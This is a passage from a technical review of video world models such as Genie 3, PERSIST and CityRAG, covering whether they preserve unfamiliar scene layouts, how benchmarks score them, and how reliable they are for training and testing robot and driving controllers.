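A likely explanation is that a visible hand in training footage usually belongs to a game character or a person, who would be stopped by walls, while footage without a hand includes flying cameras and fly-throughs of 3D models. Genie 3 would then be using the picture to recognise a genre of training video and applying that genre's rules, which is a form of environment recognition, even though it otherwise keeps its scenes well. Xu and colleagues report no counts for this pattern, so it remains an observation. They saw a similar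 one in Tencent's HY-World 1.5, where users could steer a visible character mainly in scenes that looked like particular styles of game.

### Unfamiliar to whom?

Outsiders cannot check whether any of these pictures were unfamiliar to the models. The Genie 3 announcement does not describe the training data. Huang and colleagues reviewed the official releases of rival systems in August 2026 and found no public weights, code or data for Genie 3. Yu and colleagues had earlier listed the sources of Genie 2's game footage as unknown. Even a picture unlike anything in everyday life, such as a floating saxophonist, may be familiar to a model, because a large collection of internet video may include many music videos with similar scenes.

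Huang and colleagues committed to releasing all their processed clips from the second stage, with the reasons for every rejection, so anyone can check how rare surreal architecture is among them. Outsiders can't run the same check on the video that trained the underlying generators, because the release doesn't include it.

Another weakness of generated images as tests is that a video generator trained on internet footage may have seen many similar ones. An image generator learns from pictures on the internet, so the surreal pictures it draws on request are likely to be typical of those online. Xu and colleagues also edited or regenerated their starting images to make overlap with training data less likely. This guards against a model having memorised the exact picture, but a regenerated picture of a street still shows a familiar kind of scene.

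Public test sets can have the opposite problem, because their images may come from datasets that a model has trained on. *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took starting frames from well-known datasets and from simulators. Of the 700 existing clips it selected for action tests, 160 came from DL3DV-10K and SpatialVID. SolarWM trains on clips from both datasets. It was not among the 14 models tested, but if it had been, nearly a quarter of those clips would have come from its training sources.

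### Scores that don't look at the walls

A drawing has no true continuation to compare a model's video with, so benchmarks tend to score what they can check without one. iWorld-Bench has nine measures: four of picture quality, including whether brightness and colour stay close to those of the first frames, three of the smoothness and accuracy of the camera's movement, and two of memory. A model could do well on most of them even if it turned a brick maze in the starting image into an equally bright hedge maze.

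The main memory measure compares pairs of frames at equal distances from the middle of an out-and-back path. If the camera hardly moves, the pairs will match whatever the model remembers. AC3D has the highest score of the 14 models, 0.907, but the third-lowest accuracy in following camera commands. VideoX-Fun-Wan scored 0.901 with the second-highest accuracy. The score alone therefore can't show whether a model remembered the scene or barely moved the camera.

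Many of Fang and colleagues' starting frames come from recorded video, so for part of their test they have the real footage that followed. In one task, a model receives the recorded camera path and has to follow it. The researchers use the real footage only to recover its camera path and compare that with the path in the generated video. Comparing the positions of walls and objects in the two videos would also test whether the model gets the layout right, at least for whatever the first frame shows.

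Their results also give a rough indication of how adding control affects a video generator. HY-World 1.5 was developed from HunyuanVideo-1.5, and AC3D from CogVideoX. Image quality fell from 0.71 to 0.67 with HY-World 1.5 and from 0.65 to 0.46 with AC3D. Control accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.75 with HY-World 1.5 but fell from 0.60 to 0.58 with AC3D, although AC3D did better at retracing its path. The table therefore only partly supports Fang and colleagues' claim that both models gained much better control. The lower image quality does show that the second training stage can damage what a model learned in the first, although it doesn't show that the model loses the scene.

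*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models on five dimensions, including adherence to the given setting, and found that none of 20 models was strong on all five. The name of the setting dimension suggests that it comes closest to measuring whether a model preserves a scene. But a rollout can adhere to a setting such as "a snowy village" even if the church and the bridge swap places.

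### A test that could detect fallback

A better test would use places that the model has never seen and that the tester has maps of. A game engine can generate buildings from random numbers, so a tester could make 100 new ones and keep them private. The engine should render each building in several styles, from photographic to bizarre, to separate the effects of layout and appearance. With an open model such as SolarWM, the tester could also repeat the last stage of training without one type of building, such as those with round rooms.

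Each run starts from one image and a neutral text description, so that the text can't help the model keep the scene consistent. The camera moves forward, looks away and comes back. At each moment, software estimates the camera's position from the generated video, and the engine renders the true view from that position, so a model isn't penalised for moving the camera too fast.

The comparison should cover only surfaces that the starting image showed, because the model has to invent the rest. Let $V_t$ be the set of pixels at time $t$ where the true view shows such a surface, $d_t(p)$ the true distance to it at pixel $p$, and $\hat d_t(p)$ the distance estimated from the generated frame. Layout agreement is the share of these pixels where the two distances differ by less than 10%:

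$$A(t) = \frac{1}{|V_t|}\,\Big|\Big\{\, p \in V_t : \frac{|\hat d_t(p) - d_t(p)|}{d_t(p)} < 0.1 \Big\}\Big|.$$

A fall in $A(t)$ shows that the layout has changed, but not what has replaced it. For that, the tester searches the training data for the scene nearest to each generated frame. Let $f$ be a network that turns an image into a list of features, $\hat o_t$ the generated frame, $o_t$ the true view and $x_i$ the training frames. The pull towards the training data is

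$$F(t) = \min_i \lVert f(o_t) - f(x_i)\rVert \;-\; \min_i \lVert f(\hat o_t) - f(x_i)\rVert.$$

The first term is needed because an accurate video of a walk through an unusual building may still show an ordinary corridor. $F(t)$ is positive only if the generated frame is closer to the training data than the true view is.

| Layout agreement $A$ | Pull $F$ | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Near zero | The model keeps the scene |
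| Stays high | Positive | It keeps the layout but replaces the look, as in the *Minecraft* collapse |
| Falls | Negative | The picture breaks down |
| Falls | Positive | Fallback |

The same runs started from buildings in the training data would show how much $A$ falls through ordinary accumulated error and how large $F$ becomes by chance. A hundred buildings would be enough for a useful estimate. If the model fell back in 20 of them, the standard error would be 4 percentage points. Repeating each run with different noise would show whether the model falls back more often in particular buildings, but it wouldn't be a substitute for testing more buildings.

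The search is practical for SolarWM. Taking ten frames from each of its 1.43 million clips would require about 14 million comparisons per generated frame, which ordinary similarity-search software can handle. The search would miss any resemblance to the video used to train the underlying generators, so a low $F$ would be weaker evidence than a high one.

Outsiders can't run this search for Genie 4, but they can measure $A(t)$, and a minute is long enough to look away and back. Comparing styles would be especially useful because the private buildings are equally new to the model in every style. If layout agreement is high in photographic versions and low in bizarre ones, either the unusual look is causing the loss or the software is worse at judging distance in strange pictures. Running that software on the engine's own images in each style would show which explanation is right.

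## Can memory, 3D state or real photographs hold a layout in place?

A short context soon drops the frames that show a layout, and a longer one can fill up with frames the model generated, which drift. Several groups have therefore stored the layout outside the dynamics model, as a bank of old frames, a 3D map of the surroundings or photographs of the real place.

### Looking up old frames

Xiao, Lan and colleagues, in *WORLDMEM*, added a memory bank to Oasis, the *Minecraft* model. The bank stores the code of every past frame, together with the time and the camera's position and direction. Before generating a new frame, the program scores each stored frame $i$ by

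$$\alpha_i = o_i - 0.2\,\frac{d_i}{t},$$

where $o_i$ is the overlap between that frame's field of view and the current one, $d_i$ is the frame's age and $t$ is the time since the session began. A frame from the very start with 80% overlap scores 0.6, so it loses to a frame from a moment ago with 70% overlap. The program takes the best frame, discards near-duplicates of it, and repeats this until it has eight. The network then uses these eight frames, and their positions relative to the current view, as extra context.

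In the main test, Xiao and colleagues filled the bank with 600 real frames from a *Minecraft* session and had the model generate the next 100. Over 300 test videos, PSNR was 24.0 dB, compared with 17.3 dB for a model that had only the last eight frames. The typical pixel error fell from 35 levels to 16, and LPIPS from 0.438 to 0.143. When the program picked stored frames at random, PSNR was only 18.3 dB, so most of the gain depends on choosing the right frames.

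This is good evidence that the model can use a real record of a place, but a user who uploads one picture has no such record. The game also supplied the true camera positions. The test videos covered the same kinds of terrain as the training videos, such as plains and deserts, so at most the layouts were new.

A second experiment, on video tours of houses, is closer to starting from a single image. The camera followed a loop of 37 to 60 frames back to its starting point. The model with memory scored 23.3 dB, compared with 16.4 dB for the model it was built on. But the last view of a loop should match the first, so a model could score well by copying the stored starting frame, regardless of what it generated in between.

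The memory bank also stores the model's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues feed stored frames to the network as almost noise-free in both training and use, so it learns to rely on them. If the model turns a hospital corridor into a dungeon in the first second, the bank stores frames of the dungeon. The user will then probably find the same dungeon on every return, so memory would make the fallback on training data more consistent.

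The retrieval rule can fail because two frames with overlapping fields of view don't necessarily show the same things. A frame taken from behind a wall can score highly while showing only the wall. *Memory Tax* (2026), which compared several kinds of memory for world models, suggests that the extra processing can also lose information and cancel some of the benefit.

Still, a lost detail can ruin a simulation. *Mem-World* (2026) reports that a competing robot simulator with a simpler memory distorted a fork so badly that the simulated arm could no longer pick it up.

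### Rendering from a 3D state

A game engine has a map of where the walls are, so it doesn't need to search through old screenshots to find them. *Beyond Pixel Histories* (Garcin, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives a world model something similar. Its system, PERSIST, works in *Luanti*, an open-source game much like *Minecraft*, and generates each frame in four steps.

First, a diffusion model predicts a cube of space around the player, 48 blocks on each side, including what each block is made of. Its inputs are recent cubes, frames, camera positions and actions. A second network predicts where the camera is and which way it points. An ordinary geometric calculation, with no learning involved, then finds which blocks lie behind each part of the screen and how far away they are. Finally, another diffusion model generates the frame from those blocks and distances and the recent frames, adding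 texture and lighting.

The cube includes blocks outside the view, so things can happen off screen. In one example, water filled a cave out of sight and later flowed onto the player. Users can also pause, plant a tree or change the terrain in the cube, and then continue. These edits change the model's state directly, whereas GameNGen's users could only repaint pixels, with no guarantee that the model would keep the changes.

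Garcin and colleagues trained PERSIST on 460 hours of automated play in randomly generated worlds and tested it on 148 recordings from held-out worlds, so the layouts were new but the blocks and rules were familiar. In the table, FVD compares the statistics of generated and real clips (lower is better). The ratings are on a scale of 1 to 5, and 28 people gave more than 800 of them.

| Model | FVD | Consistency over time | Overall rating |
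|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 706 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| WorldMem | 596 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| PERSIST, from one image | 181 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| PERSIST, from one image and the true cube | 116 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

PERSIST did clearly better than Oasis and WorldMem, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of 3D state because the models differed in training data as well as design. Oasis and WorldMem had been trained on *Minecraft*, so Garcin and colleagues tested them on separate *Minecraft* recordings. More surprisingly, people rated WorldMem below Oasis, even though WorldMem's memory bank again started with 600 real frames. This seems at odds with the large gain Xiao and colleagues measured, but the two tests differ in too many ways to explain the discrepancy.

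The last two rows matter most for unfamiliar places. Given one image, PERSIST has to predict the whole cube, including everything behind the player, and its prediction differs each time. Inventing what the image doesn't show is legitimate, but the program then discards the user's image and generates a new first frame from the predicted cube, so that the frame and cube agree. If the model misplaces a wall from the image, the error is there before the player moves, and the 3D state then keeps the wall in the wrong place.

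Ratings can't measure how often this happens. Garcin and colleagues had the true cube for every test world, so one could count how many of the blocks visible in the starting image PERSIST places correctly. That count would directly measure whether it keeps a new layout, and would be much easier than estimating distances from generated video.

A run of 2,000 steps, or 83 seconds, suggests that the cube can correct errors in painting, but that the painter reproduces errors in the cube. After 28 seconds a tree trunk disappeared from the cube, and the painted frames showed leaves with nothing holding them up. At 37 seconds, blocks of wood appeared that shouldn't have been there. Later the ground turned yellowish while the cube stayed correct, and the model recovered the right texture within a second.

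PERSIST also loses whatever lies outside the cube. A player who walks more than about 24 blocks from a house and comes back may find something else in its place. Training also requires the true block data, which is available from a game but not from ordinary video. Garcin and colleagues suggest using other networks to estimate 3D structure from video and storing distant regions in a 3D memory bank.

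### Photographs of the actual street

A model doesn't have to invent the layout of a place that already exists. *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) announced in May 2026 that users of Google's prototype could start from a real place in the United States and optionally restyle it as a desert or an underwater scene.

The announcement ties only the "starting location" to Street View's images. It doesn't describe the model looking up more photographs as the user walks on, so the model may well invent the next street. It also gives no measurements. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* noted soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions in users' clips.

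Two research systems do fetch photographs along the route. *CityRAG* (Chou, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) starts with a picture and a path on the map. It retrieves Street View images along that path, and a video generator based on Wan 2.1 uses them to produce 73 frames. The last frame becomes the starting image for the next 73.

The photographs were taken on another day, with different cars and light. Chou and colleagues therefore trained the model on pairs of recordings of the same street at different times, using one as the reference and the other as the target. Only the buildings and roads match within a pair, so the model learns to take these from the photographs and the weather and traffic from the starting image.

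The test used 100 routes in ten cities. The training data included none of these streets, and nothing at all from two of the cities, London and São Paulo. PSNR was 15.1 dB in those two cities and 15.0 dB overall, so the model can use photographs of a city it wasn't trained on. Only 20 of the routes were in those two cities, though. All the scenes were ordinary streets without rain, snow or darkness, so the test covers new layouts much better than new appearances.

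A typical pixel error at 15 dB is still about 45 levels, partly because moving cars and small camera errors add to it. Chou and colleagues therefore also compared image features of roads, buildings and other fixed things at matching points in the generated and real videos. CityRAG's similarity score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the best rival.

The rivals weren't designed for this task, so a smaller experiment in Honolulu is better evidence of what the photographs contribute. Adding them raised the model's score on unseen streets from 14.1 dB to 16.4 dB, but LPIPS improved only from 0.505 to 0.485. The form of the information also mattered. When Chou and colleagues supplied features from a network that estimates 3D structure, instead of ordinary video frames, the model learned nothing from them and again scored 14.1 dB.

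In *Grounding World Simulation Models in a Real-World Metropolis*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for Seoul, trained on 440,000 street-view images, driving videos and simulated streets. It uses each photograph more directly. The program uses the estimated distance to every pixel to shift the nearest photograph into the camera's new viewpoint, which gives the model a rough, patchy version of the frame it must generate. The model also receives the original photographs for detail.

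To limit drift, the program places a photograph from near the end of the upcoming stretch after the frames the model is about to generate, as if it were a future frame. This gives the model an error-free image to steer towards, and the program uses a new photograph for each stretch. The starting image isn't enough because it becomes irrelevant as the camera moves away.

Seo and colleagues tested the model on 30 routes of about 100 metres in each of two cities, Busan and Ann Arbor, neither of which was in the training data. The photographs they gave the model did not include any from the test recording. The scores below exclude moving objects. HY-World 1.5, which received no photographs of the route, had the best LPIPS score of the six rival models.

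| Model | PSNR, Busan | PSNR, Ann Arbor | LPIPS, Busan | LPIPS, Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul World Model | 14.6 dB | 15.2 dB | 0.392 | 0.481 |
| Seoul World Model, fast version | 13.5 dB | 14.2 dB | 0.478 | 0.573 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 11.9 dB | 14.3 dB | 0.588 | 0.575 |

The full model did best in both cities. The fast version, which produces 15 frames per second and uses one photograph at a time instead of five, lost its advantage in Ann Arbor, where it only matched HY-World 1.5. This is a limitation because interactive use needs something like the fast version.

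Removing parts of the full model shows more clearly what the photographs contribute. In Busan, PSNR fell from 14.6 to 12.3 dB without the shifted photographs, about the level of the best competing model. It fell only to 14.1 dB without the original photographs and to 14.2 dB without the photograph placed ahead. Most of the gain in layout therefore came from working out where each surface should appear on screen, much as PERSIST does with its blocks.

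Neither system can help with a drawing, or with a street nobody has photographed. When the photographs don't match the route, CityRAG invents plausible surroundings, as an ordinary video generator would. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, the reference images didn't show the turn the user wanted to make, because the car that took them was stuck in traffic. Both models also learn to take buildings from the references, so if the photographs are out of date, they would probably show a demolished building as still standing.

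### A model that should reproduce its training map

In *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) aimed to copy one fixed place exactly. They trained separate models on two mazes and a fenced area of *Minecraft*, with 5,000 recordings of each, and tested them on the same maps. A generated corridor counts as an error if it doesn't match the real one, even if it looks plausible.

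Even this was too hard for the standard models. In the larger maze, one of them got stuck near a pink wall, and thousands of frames in a 10,000-frame rollout showed walls of a single colour. Xia and colleagues think the model was jumping between places that look alike. The map was entirely familiar, so a sudden change of place doesn't by itself show that a model has gone outside its training distribution.

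To find the cause, the researchers gave a model of the same design the player's true position and direction instead of a learned code. Its error stayed close to zero for the whole 63-step test, so the dynamics were learnable and the problem was the learned code. A tokenizer trained to reproduce pixels gives two pink walls similar codes even if they are at opposite ends of the maze, so a small prediction error can move the player from one to the other.

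Their remedy, Geometrically-Regularized World Models, lets the encoder see several recent frames, because the route to a wall helps to identify it. It also adds two terms to the training loss. With $p_i$ for the code of frame $i$, after a learned projection and scaling to length 1, they are

$$L_{\text{slow}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{different}}\; e^{-2\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2}.$$

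The first term pulls together frames from the same short stretch of a recording, and the second pushes apart frames from different recordings. Nearby places then tend to get similar codes, regardless of wall colour.

A small network could read the player's position and direction more accurately from these codes, and its squared error in the larger maze fell from 0.106 to 0.058. Rollouts in that maze were still close to the real frames after 100 steps, and occasionally after 400, while the standard model's were already wrong by step 100. They were still much worse than rollouts from the model that received true positions.

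Xia and colleagues didn't test a new map, and their method gives no reason to expect the model to preserve one. That hardly matters for their purpose, because someone simulating a single warehouse would want the model to turn a blurred or badly lit camera image into the warehouse as it was in the training data. In a general simulator, the same behaviour would count as falling back on its training data. Even in the warehouse, it becomes a fault once somebody moves a shelf, because the model may keep showing the shelf in its old position.

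## Can robots and cars be trained or tested in simulations of new places?

A world model that reverts to its training data without warning is a bigger problem when training or testing robots than in a game. A player who sees a hospital corridor turn into a dungeon knows that something has gone wrong, but a robot's controller just acts on the frames it receives. If a simulated warehouse shows a shelf in its old position, a robot could drive through the shelf's new position and still pass its test.

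A controller is the program that chooses a robot's actions from its camera images (the papers usually call it a policy). In testing, the controller acts inside the world model, and a person or another program judges whether it completed the task. In training, a learning algorithm uses those judgements to change the controller. Write $J(\pi)$ for the real success rate of controller $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its success rate in the model. Then

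$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi),$$

where $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the model's error for that controller. A test measures $\hat J$. Training raises $\hat J$, and it can do so by raising either term on the right.

### New objects on a familiar table

The best evidence on testing comes from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given the first frame from each of a two-armed robot's four cameras and the planned arm positions, the model predicts what the cameras will see. The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller on five tasks, both in the model and in more than 1,600 real trials.

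The model ranked the eight versions of the controller accurately in familiar scenes. To test it in unfamiliar ones, the researchers edited the first frame with an image generator. They added a coloured cloth or a small or large soft toy, or gave the robot a new object to handle, such as a teacup. Then they built the same scenes on a real table and ran five versions there.

For the best version, the model correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm, a new background more, and a new object the most. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.86. If that figure covers only the four kinds of change, it is weaker evidence than it looks, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 about 7% of the time.

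The researchers also measured ranking errors. With $R_i$ for the real success rate in condition $i$, and $n$ conditions, their score is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the model orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}].$$

The score was 0.06, where 0 is perfect. Putting two of the four conditions in the wrong order would give this score if their real success rates differed by 12 percentage points.

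The model underestimated success rates in both familiar and edited scenes. It could help a developer choose between controllers, but its scores would not show how often the chosen one will work. Comparing controllers was also harder on new objects, because they all did badly.

The objects were new to the controllers but may not have been new to the simulator, because Veo 2 learned from a large collection of general video that probably includes plenty of teacups. The robot and cameras stayed the same, and each episode lasted eight seconds. These results support using the model to test controllers with new objects on a familiar table, but they don't show that it could simulate an unfamiliar kitchen.

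In one simulation, a controller told to put a pink brush in a bowl fell back on its training and reached for a more familiar banana. A world model that turned the brush into a banana could produce a similar score, so someone still has to look at the frames to tell which of the two failed.

### Practising from a single photograph

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a world model with about 600 million parameters to train a controller for a robot arm. The controller starts from one photograph and an instruction, and makes eight attempts inside the model. GPT-4o judges the video of each attempt, and the learning algorithm makes actions in the successful attempts more likely. The table shows success on a real robot. The controller trained in the world model had 50 trials of each task.

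| Task | Imitation only | Practice in a conventional simulator | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The gains on the eggplant tasks are far too large to be chance. The conventional simulator even had an advantage, because it contained copies of the test scenes, while practice in the world model didn't include these tasks. But the two kinds of practice used different reward rules, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator.

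It also doesn't show that the world model can simulate a new place, because the controller practised in scenes from a familiar dataset and then applied its skills in the test scenes. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues started the practice from photographs of the test scenes, which the world model had never trained on. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, without any practice on the real robot.

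This is the most direct evidence here that a simulation of a slightly unfamiliar scene can be good enough to learn from. However, performance on other tasks generally got worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. A push from many positions will close a drawer, so the model could also have got much of the scene wrong without spoiling the practice. The paper shows rollouts from these photographs but doesn't measure their accuracy. The researchers also report that the method fails when the starting frame is far from the world model's training data.

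Some of the other results come from tests inside the simulator. Adding edited frames with distracting objects raised success from 74% to 78%, and adding new instructions raised it to 81%. The same world model provided both the training and the test, so the higher scores could partly reflect the model's errors.

A developer can also record the new place and train the model on those recordings before using the robot there. Shen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step World Models for Multi-Modal Goal Navigation*, fine-tuned a navigation model on 500 recorded paths through the one indoor scene where the robot would use it. A planner using the model then reached 73% of goals given as pictures, compared with 64% when the model had not first trained on public robot data.

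### Near misses that become successes

Most robot recordings show the task going well, because people usually collect them for controllers to imitate. A world model trained on these recordings can predict success when the robot would narrowly fail. The model is then falling back on its training data, but a check of the room's layout would miss this because the model gets the layout right.

*World-VLA-Loop* gives examples in which a real gripper narrowly misses an object, but Cosmos-Predict 2, a pretrained world model, shows it picking the object up. The paper's remedy is to train the world model on near misses as well as successes. In a real-robot test, the videos from a model trained this way showed the correct outcome in 90% of cases, compared with 54% when the near misses were left out of training.

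The researchers used this model to improve a controller on two real tasks, with 30 physical attempts at each stage.

| Stage | Cup placed on plate | Cube pushed into dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice in the model | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| After one round | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| After a second round | 15 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

Between rounds, they recorded the improved controller on the real robot and retrained the world model on those recordings. After the first round, the controller had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the model simulated that movement badly. The new recordings corrected this. Each step in the table could be due to chance, but the full rise on the cup task is unlikely to be.

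The world model had trained on about 100 recordings of each task, so both scenes were familiar. For unfamiliar action sequences, the paper shows only a few plausible examples and gives no error rate.

*GroundedDream* (2026) separates the benefit of practising in a world model from the benefit of making that model more accurate. Averaged over four real-robot tasks, a controller that practised in the corrected model had a success rate 20 points higher than one that only imitated demonstrations, and 12 points higher than one that practised in the uncorrected model. Practising even in the uncorrected model therefore raised the success rate by about 8 points.

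### Drawing the robot into the picture

A command to a robot arm is normally a list of numbers, and the world model has to learn where those numbers put the arm on the screen. It may learn this only for the scenes in its recordings. *GeniWorld* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating the arm's position from the robot's known geometry. It draws the moving arm from the camera's viewpoint, without any background, and gives these pictures to the model along with the starting image.

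The model was trained on 2,250 simulated recordings with a plain table. The test scenes combined new appearances, objects and arrangements. The results table compares ways of supplying the action to the same underlying video generator.

| Action supplied as | LPIPS, familiar → new | PSNR, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.377 → 0.366 | 11.6 → 13.7 dB |
| Drawn skeleton | 0.180 → 0.257 | 17.4 → 18.5 dB |
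| Drawn robot, added through a separate control branch | 0.094 → 0.416 | 24.0 → 14.5 dB |
| Drawn robot, joined directly to the video code | 0.055 → 0.144 | 27.6 → 22.7 dB |

The last version is by far the best in new scenes, though its typical pixel error still rises from 11 levels to 19. The version with the control branch also receives the drawn robot and does well on the plain table, but its performance nearly collapses in new scenes. So a good score in familiar scenes is a poor guide to how a design will handle unfamiliar ones.

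The drawing also gives the model part of the answer, because it shows exactly where the arm should be. The arm covers many pixels, so some of the improvement has nothing to do with predicting how objects respond. Scoring only the objects would better measure the model's physics.

Gu and colleagues then tested whether generated videos help a real robot. They started with 25 real demonstrations of each of four tasks. They added 65 generated recordings with objects in new positions, then another 65 with varied scenes. To make each generated recording, they edited a starting photograph, then either replayed recorded actions or had a person steer the arm inside the model. Each figure below comes from 80 real trials.

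| Test condition | Real data only | With both kinds of generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scene | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Objects in new positions | 37.5% | 70.0% |
| Distracting objects | 33.8% | 72.5% |
| New versions of the object | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Changed lighting | 30.0% | 52.5% |

Average success rose from 40.8% to 69.0%. The difference in the standard scene could be chance, but the others are too large for that. The generated data helped most with the kind of change it contained. Generated data with only new positions raised success with rearranged objects to 62.5%, while data with only varied scenes raised it to just 42.5%. With distracting objects, success was 38.8% using only new positions and 63.8% using only varied scenes.

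That pattern suggests that much of the gain came from the simulated variety. Some of it may still have come from the people steering the arm, who in effect supplied new demonstrations. Comparing the generated demonstrations with the same number of extra real ones would show how useful the generated ones are.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the action sequence with the best predicted result. That sequence may be good, or the model may overrate it, and a longer search finds more overrated sequences.

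Suppose a robot has one familiar plan that works 60% of the time, and the model predicts this correctly. It also has $N$ unfamiliar plans that each work only 30% of the time. The model's predictions for these are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. An unfamiliar plan looks better than the familiar one if its error exceeds 30 points, or two standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.023. The planner therefore picks an unfamiliar plan with probability

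$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^N.$$

| Unfamiliar plans searched | Chance of picking one | Average predicted success | Average real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 21% | 61% | 54% |
| 100 | 90% | 68% | 33% |

The search alone improves the predicted result while making the real result worse. The model isn't biased towards the bad plans and doesn't get worse from row to row.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in published world models. In one task, the planner must plan a route through a door between two rooms. Like Hansen and Wang's planner, it searches in rounds, with 300 action sequences in each. Its plans worked in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. In one example, the model predicted that the plan would reach the goal, but the plan led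 to the wrong side of the wall.

Such plans are hard to detect because, in all but one of the failures on this task, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame would be. The warning signals that Hansen and Wang tested on ordinary recordings may therefore be much less useful once a planner has searched for a convincing prediction. Tian and colleagues instead trained a small network to estimate the movement between consecutive predicted states, and penalised plans when this estimate differed from the planned movement. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

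The problem isn't universal. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, while in the other six it failed on at most 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all its planners overestimated the value of their plans by similar amounts. It found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than one using sampling alone. The overestimates could also come from how the researchers trained the estimate of future reward.

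Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WoVR* that as a controller trains inside a world model, its actions move away from those in the model's recordings, so the model's errors grow. They start many rollouts just before a decisive moment, such as a grasp, so that fewer errors build up before it. They also retrain the world model on recordings of the improved controller. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the average success rate of a controller with very little demonstration data rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method with the same number of recordings reached 50.9%.

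*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) likewise retrains a model on the sequences its planner proposes, after correcting their outcomes. In *DexWAC* (2026), which had only 50 recordings per task, practice inside the model raised average success from 65.5% to just 67.75%. The paper warns that longer training may exploit the model's errors, and that picking the best of many proposals makes this worse.

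To retrain a world model on new outcomes, a developer needs access to the real environment or a trusted simulator of it. A developer who has only a single photograph of a place has no such outcomes, so they can't correct the model where its errors are likely to be largest.

### Elephants and tornadoes

Simulating rare events matters most for self-driving cars, because nobody can stage enough of these events on real roads. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a driving simulator adapted from Genie 3. It generates camera images and matching lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Engineers can change the car's route, the positions of other road users or the weather.

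The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and snow on a street of palm trees. They show that the model can generate recognisable scenes far outside ordinary driving. But the announcement includes no measurements of how accurately the model predicts rare events, and no comparison of the car's performance in simulated and real ones.

Waymo may have no real counterpart to compare many of these scenes with. It says that the broad range of video behind Genie 3 lets it explore situations its own fleet never directly observed. Such video can teach a model what an elephant looks like and how it walks. But a driving test depends on things like how an elephant reacts to a braking car or how well tyres grip under moving water, and the video is much weaker evidence for those.

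Waymo also shows the car taking a different route from the one in a recording. A 3D reconstruction of the recorded drive develops visible gaps when the new route strays too far, while the learned model keeps producing realistic images. The drawback for testing is that the learned model has to generate details missing from the recording, such as what stood behind a parked lorry, and these look as real as the rest. The gaps in the reconstruction at least show where the recording ran out.

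Waymo could measure some of this with rare events that its cars have recorded, such as the vehicle driving the wrong way in one of its demonstrations. It could leave all recordings of one kind of event out of training, then start the model from the first seconds of each recording and supply the car's real actions. It could then compare other vehicles' simulated positions and speeds with the recorded ones to see how far to trust the model on events it hasn't seen. This wouldn't test events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as the elephant.

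### Ranking controllers and certifying safety

A model can rank controllers correctly despite large errors, as long as the errors are similar for every controller. For example, a model that underrates every controller by 20 points still puts them in the right order. The ranking becomes unreliable if one controller was trained in the same model, since it may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes. It can also become unreliable if a developer tests hundreds of versions and keeps the highest scorer, which is the same kind of search as in the table of plans.

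Looking for faults is also fairly safe, because people can check each suspected fault in reality. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into their starting images. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it left a pair of scissors inside. The researchers repeated both scenes in reality with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. A false alarm wastes only a little time, but the search misses any hazard the model fails to show, so a clean result is not evidence of safety.

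Training in a flawed model is acceptable for the same reason, as long as the final test is on the real robot. *World-Gymnast* and *GeniWorld* both report success rates measured on real robots.

Certifying safety is different, because it depends on the size of the error itself. Suppose a car really fails in one of every 10,000 encounters of some kind, and the model gets the outcome right 99% of the time. In 10,000 simulated encounters, about 100 outcomes will be wrong, compared with one real failure. Even if the car never failed in the simulation, the tester could conclude only that

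$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{wrong outcome}) = 0 + 0.01,$$

a limit 100 times higher than the true rate. More simulated driving wouldn't lower it, since the same model would keep making the same kinds of mistake. For comparison, the videos in *World-VLA-Loop* showed the right outcome in 84 to 90% of cases on its two real tasks, in scenes the model had trained on.

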